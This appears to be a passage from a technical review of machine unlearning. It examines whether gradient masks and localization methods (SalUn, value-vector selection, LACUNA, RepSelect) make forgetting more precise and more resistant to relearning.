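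Prototype recovery was much noisier on CIFAR-100. With no mask, the pear class scored 4%, 5% and 48% under the three seeds. The comparison between SalUn's mask and the random one was inconclusive, and Habbati and colleagues estimate that settling it would have taken about 40 classes. They rely on the linear probe for CIFAR-100 instead. On that measure, SalUn's mask, the random mask and the unmasked update were equivalent on both datasets.

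The probe can learn the forgotten class from its own labelled examples, using shapes and textures that the network picked up from the other classes, so a high score doesn't prove that the network kept knowledge of that class. On CIFAR-10, the retrained reference scored 91.8% although it had trained only on the other nine classes. SalUn's model scored 98.0%, so at most about 6 points can reflect knowledge left over from the original training. The 5-point equivalence margin covers most of that range, and a mask that removed most of the leftover knowledge could still have counted as equivalent. The measured differences between these masks, at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, are better evidence of equivalence than the formal test.

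### Random labels that may not have been random

Habbati and colleagues recorded which wrong label each model gave most often to images of the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, the label was the same with SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask, which makes the 93% harder to generalize. The models labeled horses as ships and ships as trucks, usually for more than 80% of the images. Habbati and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the learned features.

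But the new label is always the next class in alphabetical order, with truck, the last class, wrapping round to airplane, the first. On CIFAR-100, the six classes on which the three conditions agree follow the same pattern. For example, the label changes from lion to lizard and from pear to pickup truck. The simplest explanation is that the program gave every forgotten image the next label in the list instead of choosing a random label for each one.

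This would have affected every mask in the same way, so the comparison between them is still valid. But the 93% recovery may overstate how much true random labelling leaves behind. Training a network to label every horse as a ship does not push the horse images' activations apart, whereas labels that vary from image to image might.

### Why the choice of weights made so little difference

Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to gradient concentration. Before masking, about 92% of the forget gradient's energy (its squared length) on CIFAR-10 lies in the late layers, meaning the last two blocks of the network and the classifier. All the masks therefore act on the same part of the network, so the choice of individual weights makes little difference.

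But the late layers also hold most of the weights. The final block and classifier contain 75.2% of them, and the shares that Habbati and colleagues give for SalUn's mask imply that the block before holds about another 19%. So 92% of the energy lies in about 94% of the weights, which means it is not concentrated in the late layers. On CIFAR-100 these layers have only 81% of the energy, less than their share of the weights. A random mask would also put about 94% of its open weights there. A simpler explanation may be that any mask of this density leaves millions of weights free to change in the same large layers, enough to make the network classify a horse as a ship.

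Habbati and colleagues also measured how far the masks for different classes overlap, using the Jaccard index. This is the number of weights open in both masks divided by the number open in at least one. Two random masks of 50% density would score about 0.333. On CIFAR-10, the mask for one class scored 0.397 against masks for other classes and 0.395 against a mask computed from the retain set. They conclude that SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it has to forget.

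An index of 0.397 doesn't support that reading. It means that two masks share about 57% of their open weights, when chance alone would give 50%, so masks for different classes are nearly as different as random ones. The differences could reflect something specific to each class or just noise in the gradients. Comparing two masks for the same class, each computed from half of its images, would help to show which. The overlap between SalUn's mask and the Fisher mask was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, so testing the Fisher mask added little independent evidence.

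### Freezing the late layers

To test their explanation, Habbati and colleagues froze the final block and the classifier and trained only the earlier layers, which hold 24.8% of the weights. This mask reduced forget accuracy to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, although on CIFAR-100 it usually took two or three passes where the gradient-based masks took one. The result refuted the idea that a mask has to include late-layer weights for the model to stop predicting a class. Changing the early weights alters the activations that reach the late layers, and that was enough to change the prediction.

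It also showed that the choice of layers can matter a great deal, although choosing different weights across the whole network had no clear effect. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was 59.0% when only early layers changed and 25.5% with SalUn's mask. Tripling the learning rate left the early-layer figure at 59.4%.

Habbati and colleagues discount this difference because the linear probe could still detect the class in both cases. They conclude that a loss computed on the network's outputs won't erase a class, whichever weights the mask selects. The probe results only weakly support so broad a claim, because the retrained reference also scores well on the probe. On CIFAR-10, the early-layer mask scored 96.8%, which closes about a fifth of the gap between SalUn and the reference, yet Habbati and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent.

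The experiments cover whole-class forgetting in one small image classifier. Habbati and colleagues did not test a language model, and they say that other architectures may distribute their gradients differently. Their equivalence tests compare what remains of the forgotten class, so they don't show whether SalUn's mask protects the other classes better than a random one.

### Putting the knowledge in a known place

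Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, made the comparison on language models, with a focus on the trade-off between forgetting and retention. (They are not the team behind MUSE.) Their unit is the value vector. An MLP layer in a language model first computes a list of coefficients m₁, m₂, … from its input and then outputs

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …,

where each v is a value vector, a row of the layer's second weight matrix. Some interpretability research treats these vectors as the place where the model stores facts.

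They first tested existing selection rules. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on TOFU's fictitious authors, then used NPO to unlearn a tenth of the data while updating only 10% of the value vectors. MemFlex and WAGLE selected the vectors by their gradients, while a rule called Activations selected those with large coefficients on the forget set.

To compare the selections fairly, Lee and colleagues mixed the unlearned and original weights in 21 proportions, a technique from Wang and colleagues. They measured forgetting and retention by extraction strength, plotted one against the other for every mixture, and took the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. They also recorded TOFU's forget quality when utility had dropped to 95% of its original value. Forget quality scores are negative because they are logarithms of p-values, and closer to zero is better.

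| Selection of value vectors | Area, Llama | Forget quality, Llama | Area, OLMo | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did better on both measures and both models. MemFlex and WAGLE might have been at a disadvantage because they were not designed to select value vectors, so Lee and colleagues also ran WAGLE in its original form, which scores individual weights. Its area was 0.532, compared with 0.536 for a random mask, and its forget quality was again worse. However, this version allowed 80% of the weights to change, and any two masks that large share most of their weights.

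Lee and colleagues set the learning rate for each mask so that forgetting was nearly complete, and the random mask needed a rate six times as high as WAGLE or Activations did. The selected vectors probably had more influence on the forget-set answers, so smaller steps were enough, but this did not make them safer to change.

Poor selection rules might still hide a real advantage for the right weights, so Lee and colleagues next built models in which they knew where the target was. (Checking one localization method against another would be circular, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, since it shows only whether the two agree.) They proceeded in three steps:

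1. Fine-tune the whole model on the retain set only. This model is the retrained reference.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and teach the model the forget set by updating only those.
3. Unlearn the forget set while updating either the same vectors or an equally large random group that excludes them.

Updating the vectors known to hold the target was hardly better than updating the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning losses on each of the two models, with five seeds. The correct vectors had the larger area in four of these eight comparisons, and the wrong ones did in the other four. With NPO on Llama, for example, the areas were 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. No difference was statistically significant, and a further test on invented personal records gave the same result.

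Unlike Habbati and colleagues, they didn't run an equivalence test, so a modest benefit remains possible. Forget quality with NPO on Llama averaged −8.56 for the correct vectors and −9.45 for the wrong ones, but the scores varied too much between seeds to attribute the difference to the location. Even −8.56 is far below the threshold for passing TOFU's test, which is about −1.3 on a base-10 scale. All these comparisons are therefore between models that kept 95% of their original utility and were still easy to distinguish from the retrained reference.

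Losses based on final answers might be too indirect to exploit a known location. To check this, Lee and colleagues trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the retrained reference. Training the wrong vectors matched the reference about as well as training the correct ones. They conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on one fixed set of weights, because adjusting other weights can produce similar behaviour.

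### What the known location does not tell

The design of the experiment may explain why the correct location helped so little. Lee and colleagues picked the target vectors at random from a model that already knew the retain set, so other knowledge presumably relied on those vectors as much as on any other vectors. Knowing where training stored the target helps protect other knowledge only if little else depends on the same place, as with the first weight in the three-weight example. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that confining a fact to 10% of the value vectors is artificial, and that ordinary training, which updates every weight, might give different results.

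Lee and colleagues' result is also little evidence about removal, because they measured the models' answers and ran no recovery test. When unlearning updates the wrong vectors, the vectors that learned the forget set stay unchanged. The model gives different answers because changes elsewhere counteract those vectors, and undoing the changes would bring all the knowledge back. Updating the correct vectors makes it possible to erase what they learned, but doesn't guarantee it. The two kinds of model could therefore differ in ways that the scores don't show.

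*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies "concept vectors", value vectors that encode particular concepts, in two language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them during inference, so a model's answers alone may not show whether knowledge has been removed. Damaging the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks. This shows that the located weights matter in the model before further training, but ablating weights differs from training them under a gradient mask.

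### Editing where the model looks a fact up

The best evidence for careful selection comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the role of the selected weights matters. When a language model completes a sentence about an athlete's sport, MLP layers in the earlier part of the network first add the sport to the model's internal representation of the athlete, a stage the paper calls fact lookup. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

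Researchers usually find important components by output tracing, which measures how much the final answer changes when they disturb or restore each one. One version, causal tracing, corrupts the input, restores one component's normal activation, and measures how much of the correct answer returns. Guo and colleagues expected such methods to favour the extraction stage because it acts directly on the answer. Editing that stage could leave the fact itself in place, so a different question could still elicit it.

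To find the lookup stage, they trained a linear probe after every layer to predict the athlete's sport and selected the MLP layers where the probe's accuracy rose fastest. They then trained three models of 7 to 9 billion weights to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes while keeping other facts unchanged. All the selections they compared had the same number of trainable weights, except for baselines that trained the whole model or all its MLP layers.

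Guo and colleagues tested the edited models with multiple-choice questions, a format that the editing had not used. Models edited at the lookup stage chose the new sport more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. They report that the same conclusions held against random components and random MLP layers. The experiment therefore compared selection directly with chance, and selection worked better.

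They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers when the edited layers had been chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when the lookup layers had been edited. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among three sports, so the models edited in the lookup layers had probably kept many of their false answers.

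Linear probes supported the same conclusion. In the models edited by output tracing, a probe on the early layers could still identify the true sport almost perfectly. In those edited at the lookup stage, it detected the true sport least often and the false one most often. These probes are more informative than the one on CIFAR-10 because they were trained only on athletes whose facts had not been edited, so they could not learn the forgotten answers from their training data. But Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the lookup layers, so the multiple-choice and retraining results are more independent evidence.

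The advantage did not hold on every task. When the edit changed every basketball player's sport to golf, for example, most selections performed about equally well. The retraining test was informative for only one task. When the forget set was a whole sport, relearning half of the athletes revealed the answer for the rest, and on CounterFact, a broader collection of facts, the answers did not return under any selection. The main experiments also replaced facts with false ones. A strongly learned false answer may resist retraining better than a missing answer would, so the results may not fully apply to methods that try to leave no answer.

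### Locations that move during training

Chen and colleagues found that a task's circuit changes during fine-tuning, then tested whether a circuit found beforehand is still a useful guide. They compared three ways of training Mistral-7B: updating every weight, updating only the 800 components in the pre-training circuit, and updating 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLP components as the circuit.

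For arithmetic, both restricted methods did better than updating everything, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random selection. Chen and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights made the task easier. They think the original circuit contains only some of the components that training will need, and that freezing the rest hinders training.

To support this, they first trained the model without restrictions and found the circuit in the result. They then went back to the original model and updated only the components in that circuit. This gave clearly better accuracy on both arithmetic and the task they wanted to preserve. The method is impractical because it needs a complete unrestricted run first, but it shows that selection can help when the selected components match where the changes will end up.

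Chen and colleagues also tested unlearning on two targets, WMDP's biology questions and induction. Induction is the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Petunia Durs" with "ley" after seeing the surname once. The table gives accuracy on the target and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions the model was meant to keep answering.

| Target | Weights updated | Accuracy on target (lower is better) | Accuracy on OpenBookQA (higher is better) |
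|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| WMDP biology | Random components | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| WMDP biology | Circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random components | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Circuit | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Selecting the circuit instead of random components improved forgetting by 2.0 points and retention by 1.6 points on biology, but by only 0.3 and 0.8 on induction. This fits Chen and colleagues' findings about circuits, since induction relies mostly on attention components, which move more than MLP components. But the differences are small, and accuracy on the biology questions was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, which left little room for one selection to outperform the other.

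### Whether the findings conflict

Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether location matters. Lee and colleagues measured how much other knowledge a model loses for a given amount of forgetting. Guo and colleagues found the clearest gains when they tested the model with a different question format or after retraining it. Both results could hold for the same model if two masks led to similar answers to the original questions, but only one of them altered the stored fact on which other questions depend.

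Their random controls also differ. Lee and colleagues scattered both groups of value vectors across the whole model, so each group probably included vectors from the lookup layers and later ones. Guo and colleagues selected whole layers that perform a particular step. Guo and colleagues' result is closer to that of the early-layer experiment by Habbati and colleagues, where moving the update to different layers also changed what a test could recover.

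Those two results are in tension, though. Editing the lookup layers of a language model made the forgotten fact harder to recover, whereas restricting the update to the early layers of an image classifier made the forgotten class easier to recover on CIFAR-100. The results may not contradict each other, since the networks and tasks are so different, but they are evidence against a general rule about which layers to update.

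A more direct test of the disagreement would be to retrain the two kinds of model that Lee and colleagues built and measure how quickly the forgotten answers return. It isn't clear which kind would relearn them more slowly. Updating the wrong vectors leaves the original knowledge in place, which should make it easy to restore. But in the three-weight example, the answer came back completely after the update to the better-chosen weight and not at all after the update to the shared one.

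## What happens when it is known which weights hold the knowledge?

Lee and colleagues knew which weights had learned the forget set, but they had no recovery test, so they couldn't tell whether updating the right weights makes forgetting last longer. Boglioni and colleagues added that test in LACUNA, a testbed released in July 2026. They trained details about invented people into chosen weights of two language models, then checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights. A method given the right weights forgot well, and it leaked the least on email addresses afterwards. It also differed from the competing methods in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the result to location alone.

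### Why attribution methods cannot check one another

An attribution method scores each weight by how much it seems to contribute to an answer. Researchers need to know which weights hold a fact to check whether those weights score highest. In an ordinary model, they can only compare the scores with those from another attribution method, and the two may agree because they share a flaw. For example, SalUn's mask and the Fisher mask overlapped heavily on CIFAR-10, but both rank weights by their forget-set gradients. Successful unlearning isn't a better check, because Lee and colleagues found that updating the wrong value vectors worked about as well.

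A model with two weights shows why gradients in particular can fail to locate knowledge. The weights start at (0, 0), and the model learns to output 3 for the input (1, 1) with only the first weight free to change. The weights become (3, 0), so the first weight holds the whole fact. The forget loss from the three-weight example has a gradient of (3, 3) here, which ranks the two weights equally. The gradient measures how much changing a weight now would affect the answer, and that can be the same for a weight that learned the fact and one that did not.

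### How LACUNA fixes the location

LACUNA avoids the circle by deciding the location before the model learns anything about the invented people. Boglioni and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, two openly released language models, and continued their pretraining in this way:

1. Divide the people into six groups, three to be forgotten later and three to be kept.
2. Give each group a random mask covering 5% of the eligible weights, with no weight in more than one mask.
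3. Compute the gradient for each training example separately and multiply it by the mask of that person's group.
4. Add up the masked gradients and take one training step.

They mixed in neutral text so that all the weights were trained for the same number of steps. Otherwise the weights holding personal details might have stood out only because they had been trained more. Afterwards they tuned the models to answer questions, using low-rank adapters in the last two layers.

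The 5% mask was the smallest that worked, because with masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized the details well enough to be useful. Even at 5%, the models memorized less than they did when training could change every weight. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole attention heads and neurons, which produced about as much memorization as scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture.

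The tests cover email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers. The forget and retain sets always contain different kinds of information, such as email addresses to forget and license numbers to keep, because some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same kind. This makes retention easier than it would be for a company that has to delete one customer's email address and keep everyone else's.

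### Measuring localization precision

Localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the true mask gets a higher score than a randomly chosen weight outside it. In the simplest version, the score is how far unlearning moved the weight.

Suppose the true mask covers two of five weights. Unlearning moves those two by 0.9 and 0.3, and the other three by 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Pairing each weight inside the mask with each weight outside it gives six pairs. The inside weight moved further in five of them, so the precision is 5/6, or about 0.83.

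This number is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of inside weights scoring above a cut-off against the share of outside weights above it, as the cut-off falls from the highest score. In the example, the curve has a height of 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

A precision of 1 means that every inside weight scored higher than every outside weight, and random changes would give 0.5. The measure does not reflect how large the changes are. If unlearning had changed the two inside weights by 0.002 and 0.001 and left the rest unchanged, its precision would be 1, even though it had removed almost nothing.

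Boglioni and colleagues used several scores besides the size of the change. One measures whether unlearning reversed the direction in which the weight moved when the model learned the details. Another subtracts the change that the same method makes in a model whose masked weights don't hold those details. They also used logistic regression to combine the scores. They report the highest precision that any score or the combination gave, which favours every method.

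### The methods compared

SimNPO trains all the weights, while MemFlex compares gradients to choose which modules to update.

AlphaEdit comes from knowledge editing, which normally replaces one fact with another. It changes a few MLP matrices, here in layers 4 to 8, a range chosen based on earlier research. To protect other knowledge, it allows only changes Δ that satisfy Δk ≈ 0 for the inputs k it has to preserve, so the matrix's output for those inputs stays nearly the same. For example, if the preserved input is (1, 0), a row of the matrix can change only in its second entry. Changing that entry can still have a large effect on the forget input (1, 1), but if the forget input is (1, 0.01), the same effect requires a change 100 times as large.

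*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning as an edit that replaces an answer with a refusal or an empty response. Of the editing methods tested, AlphaEdit was one of the two best and the least affected by rephrased questions. It outperformed all the unlearning baselines on knowledge from pretraining, but only one of them on knowledge added by fine-tuning. LACUNA's personal details seem closer to the fine-tuned knowledge, because the models learned them late and in a narrow format.

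OracleGrad, the fourth method, is an idealized baseline that receives the true forget mask and runs plain gradient difference on the weights in that mask. No developer could use it on an ordinary model, but it can indicate what a perfect localization method might achieve.

### Forgetting, retention and utility

The table gives exact memorization on the forget set after unlearning. Lower is better.

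| Model and detail | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, email address | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 1B, phone number | 39.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 1B, birth city | 56.6% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 1B, driver's license | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 7B, email address | 37.1% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| 7B, phone number | 29.5% | 9.9% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| 7B, birth city | 46.5% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
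| 7B, driver's license | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

OracleGrad outperforms the other methods most clearly on email addresses in the 1B model, the case Boglioni and colleagues feature in their main text. In the other cases, MemFlex usually caused about as much forgetting as OracleGrad, and SimNPO caused more forgetting of phone numbers in both models.

OracleGrad kept exact memorization on the retain set at 100% in all eight cases. SimNPO did so in seven, but dropped to 72.7% when used to remove birth cities from the 1B model. MemFlex stayed at 96.9% or above, but it did some damage to the 7B model that this metric doesn't measure. The correct tokens were still the most probable, but the probability of the whole correct answer was between 0% and 25%, compared with more than 99% for OracleGrad.

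AlphaEdit's retention was poor, between 41% and 71% on the 7B model, although the model's MMLU score did not fall. This is probably because Boglioni and colleagues estimated the inputs to preserve from Wikipedia text alone for the 7B model, so nothing specifically protected the retained profiles. They included retain data for the 1B model and got somewhat better retention. They also found that the activations for forget and retain questions overlap heavily because the questions share a format, so more aggressive settings damaged both sets almost equally.

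The methods differ most in how well they preserve general ability. On the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, while OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5. SimNPO's forgetting scores at 7B therefore come from a badly damaged model. Boglioni and colleagues describe SimNPO's loss of general ability as slight, but they are discussing the 1B model.

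### Precision and leakage

For email addresses in the 1B model, OracleGrad's localization precision was 0.915 and SimNPO's was 0.515. The 7B results were similar across all four kinds of detail: about 0.91 for OracleGrad, between 0.512 and 0.516 for SimNPO, and 0.500 for both AlphaEdit and MemFlex. The existing methods therefore changed the weights that held the details hardly more than they changed other weights.

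Boglioni and colleagues then tried to bring the details back by fine-tuning each unlearned model on the details of other invented people. The original model had memorized these details, but they were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The researchers prompted each fine-tuned model up to 200 times for each of 100 forget-set profiles and counted a profile as leaked if the right detail appeared at least once. This test is sensitive, because a detail that appears in only 1% of attempts has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200.

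AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set in the attack on email addresses. SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked the least. But SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted the attack equally well on numerical details, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model, with a precision of 0.500.

The larger model leaked much less than the smaller one throughout. Boglioni and colleagues don't know whether larger models are more robust or whether their simple attack works less well on them. The attack reused the set-up for question answering, which trains only small adapters in the last two layers, so training all the weights might recover more.

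### Does precision make forgetting last?

Boglioni and colleagues see a link between precision and real erasure. The evidence for it comes mainly from OracleGrad, which almost inevitably has high precision because it is designed to change only the weights in the true mask. If all the other weights stayed unchanged, its precision would fall below 1 only because some weights inside the mask had not changed. A precision of 0.915 would then mean that at least 17% of the weights inside the mask had not changed.

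OracleGrad also differs from SimNPO in its loss and in how many weights it can change. One could isolate the effect of location by running gradient difference twice, once with the true mask and once with a wrong mask of the same size, and then attacking both models. Lee and colleagues' experiment did not include the attack, and LACUNA has no wrong-mask comparison.

Among the other methods, precision explains little of the difference in leakage. SimNPO's precision score is barely above MemFlex's, yet SimNPO leaked far fewer email addresses. Some of that gap is due to incomplete forgetting, since the 1B model unlearned with MemFlex still predicted 36.8% of the email tokens before the attack began. MemFlex also trained for 20 passes over the data, compared with 200 for SimNPO and OracleGrad.

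Some leaks may be guesses. An email address often contains its owner's name, and 200 attempts could be enough to guess a common pattern or a large city, but a license number is practically impossible to guess. SimNPO's and OracleGrad's leaks came largely from the same profiles, and Boglioni and colleagues suggest another reason for them, that some details may be harder to unlearn. Running the same attack on a model that had never learned these profiles would help separate the two explanations.

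The scattered masks also contributed to the low precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Every module contains roughly the same share of target weights, so choosing one module over another can't raise precision above chance. Boglioni and colleagues checked precision within the modules that these methods edit and found no improvement, but a method that changes a whole matrix at once is poorly suited to picking out scattered entries. The masks made of whole heads and neurons would have given such methods a fairer test.

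### Squaring this with the finding that location hardly matters

The two-weight model shows how Lee et al. and Boglioni et al. could both be right. Its weights are (3, 0), so the first weight holds the whole fact. The rows of the table differ in which weights are changed to reduce the output for (1, 1) to 0. The last column gives that output after further training on the input (0, 1) with the answer 0, which the original model already gave.

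| Weights changed | New weights | Precision | Output for (1, 1) | Output after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both equally | (1.5, −1.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second only | (3, −3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All three updates achieve the same output-level forgetting, so it doesn't depend on changing a particular set of weights. But when only the second weight changes, the first still holds the fact and the second cancels it. Further training removes the cancellation and the answer returns in full, even though that training contains no information about the answer. In the three-weight example, even a well-placed change was easy to reverse, but in that case the later training supplied part of the forgotten answer.

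This is a reason to expect precise unlearning to last longer, and LACUNA's results on email addresses fit it. But the weights that store a fact may not be the best ones to train. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught the language model Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through either its ordinary weights or a low-rank adapter. Their localization score identified where the facts were stored with an area under the ROC curve of 0.981. They then used NPO to unlearn each of 36 facts, once in each place, and scored each result as forgetting minus damage to other abilities. Training the place where the fact was stored gave the better score for only 17 of the 36.

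The adapter won 35 of the 36 comparisons regardless of where the fact was stored. If half the facts were in each place, as the paired design suggests, that alone would produce a figure near 18, the same as chance. The experiment shows that one kind of update can be better for reasons unrelated to storage, but not that, among weights of the same kind, updating the weights that hold the fact is no better than updating others. Qian and colleagues also leave stronger tests of forgetting to future work, so their result is more about the trade-off that Lee and colleagues measured than about whether the forgetting lasts.

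They propose scoring groups of weights by the predicted effect of the unlearning step itself:

(F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε).

F is the predicted gain in forgetting, R and P are the predicted damage to the retain set and to other protected behaviour, N is the change on neutral text, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Which groups are best depends heavily on the loss. On questions derived from TOFU, the groups selected for NPO and for SimNPO had a Jaccard index of 0.143, which means two selections of equal size shared a quarter of their members.

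Their method, which can also revise the selection partway through unlearning, scored higher on average than three chosen competitors on LACUNA's 7B model with both NPO and SimNPO. With gradient difference, the rankings varied with the kind of detail and the random seed. These runs can't show how much knowing the location helps, because each group is a whole column of a matrix. A column of 4,000 weights would contain about 200 from any one of LACUNA's scattered masks, give or take 14, so the columns hardly differ in how much of a person's details they store.

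Ordinary training can spread knowledge over every weight, so knowledge learned that way may have no comparable location. LACUNA's models had to be prevented from spreading it. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that precise localization may be unrealistic in ordinarily trained models. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine what the model learns from it to chosen weights from the beginning, as gradient routing does.

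## What can be recovered after masked unlearning?

After ordinary training, a developer can no longer confine unwanted knowledge to chosen weights. Short of retraining the model, they can only unlearn the knowledge and test how much of it comes back. Researchers have mostly run these tests on methods without a gradient mask, and have found that a little further training, rounding the weights to 4 bits, or rewording the question often restores much of the knowledge. The few tests of masked methods suggest that which weights are updated affects how much can be recovered, but hardly any separate the effect of the mask from that of the rest of the method.

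### Further training

Further training can restore an answer that unlearning has only suppressed, as when the second weight cancelled the first in the two-weight model. This may take far less data than teaching the facts from scratch.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes information or only suppresses it. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then asked about other facts from the same collection that could not be guessed from the first group. Fine-tuning restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, though none of the unlearning methods tested used a gradient mask.

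Some of that 88% may be due to chance, since random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. If a model scored 60% on four-option questions before unlearning and 53% after the attack, it recovered 88% of its accuracy but only 80% of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing. The attack would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

The 88% applies to facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more durable when researchers add the facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, as in TOFU. It may also look more durable in LACUNA's leakage test, because those models learned the personal details late too.

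Later training can recover the target even when the new data contains none of it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) called this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* and demonstrated it on three benchmarks, again with unmasked methods. Training on public medical articles led an unlearned model to produce hazardous biological knowledge. General encyclopaedia text about Harry Potter led another to reproduce passages from the novels.

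*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that benign relearning depends more on similar sentence structure than on a shared topic, which plays a limited role. If most forget-set questions have the same form, unlearning may suppress that form along with the facts, and later training on any text with that form could revive both. Varying the sentence structure in the forget set reduced benign relearning and made forgetting faster. Because this changes the data rather than which weights are updated, a developer could combine it with a mask.

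Two masked methods described earlier did comparatively well after further training. Most of MUDMAN's lead over TAR came from its sign mask, and in LACUNA, the method that trained only the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses.

### RepSelect and the directions that relearning restores

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) try to explain in *RepSelect* why further training reverses unlearning so easily. They recorded the inputs to a language model's MLP layers on forget-set text and found the principal components, the directions along which those inputs vary most. When the target was hazardous biology, the 50 strongest directions in Llama 3.1 8B also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on retain-set text. These directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and common words such as "the", while weaker ones corresponded to specialized details.

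The researchers then imitated an attacker by fine-tuning on forget data for 50 steps. Of the resulting weight change within the directions they analysed, 34% fell in the top 50 directions. The unlearning baselines put a similar share of their change there, between 33% and 41%, which may be why relearning so easily undoes their unlearning. For RepSelect, the share was about 6%.

One of the paper's figures fits this account poorly. The ratio of forget-set to retain-set variance is 3.6 to 4.3 in the strongest directions and 1.3 to 1.4 in the weakest. Taken literally, these ratios mean that the strongest directions are relatively more specific to the target rather than less. The case for avoiding them then depends on the experiments and on how much of the retained text involves those directions in absolute terms.

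RepSelect works as follows:

1. Train a temporary low-rank adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the model readily shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.
2. With the adapter in place, add up the gradient of the unlearning loss over the whole forget set.
3. Split each MLP matrix's gradient into pieces by singular value decomposition and weaken the 512 strongest.
4. Discard the adapter and apply the weakened gradient to the original weights in one step.

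The weakening is severe enough to reverse the order of the strongest pieces. A piece with strength λ gets the new strength

λ_min² / λ,

where λ_min is the smallest strength among the pieces being weakened. Suppose a gradient has pieces of strength 10, 4, 2 and 1, and the method weakens the first three. Their strengths become 0.4, 1 and 2, while the fourth stays at 1. The piece that would have dominated the update now contributes least.

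Bai and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their spectral method, keeping the strongest pieces of the gradient and dropping the weak ones. Their gradient included the retain loss, unlike the one Sondej and colleagues decomposed. Bai and colleagues mainly wanted the model to resemble a retrained one, whereas Sondej and colleagues wanted the forgetting to survive an attack.

RepSelect can change every entry of an MLP matrix, so it is not a gradient mask. But it leaves the attention layers fixed, as a coarse mask would.

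### What remains after relearning

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three language models and five targets: hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about famous people, approval of animal abuse, and flattery of the user. The five baselines were gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs. They did not include MUDMAN or any other method that uses a gradient mask.

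The researchers limited the damage each method could do by capping the KL divergence between the unlearned and original models' predictions on ordinary encyclopaedia text at 0.01. They then trained each unlearned model for ten passes on harmful examples that didn't overlap with the test set, and recorded the highest probability it gave to the test answers at any point. They tuned every method for this score.

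In all 15 combinations of model and target, RepSelect left a larger drop in answer probability after relearning than the best baseline, by a factor of 4 to 40 with a median of 10. The next table shows RepSelect's scores on two targets. The "adaptive attack" column shows results against an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and trains mainly in the weaker directions where RepSelect makes its changes.

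| Model and target | After unlearning | After relearning | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

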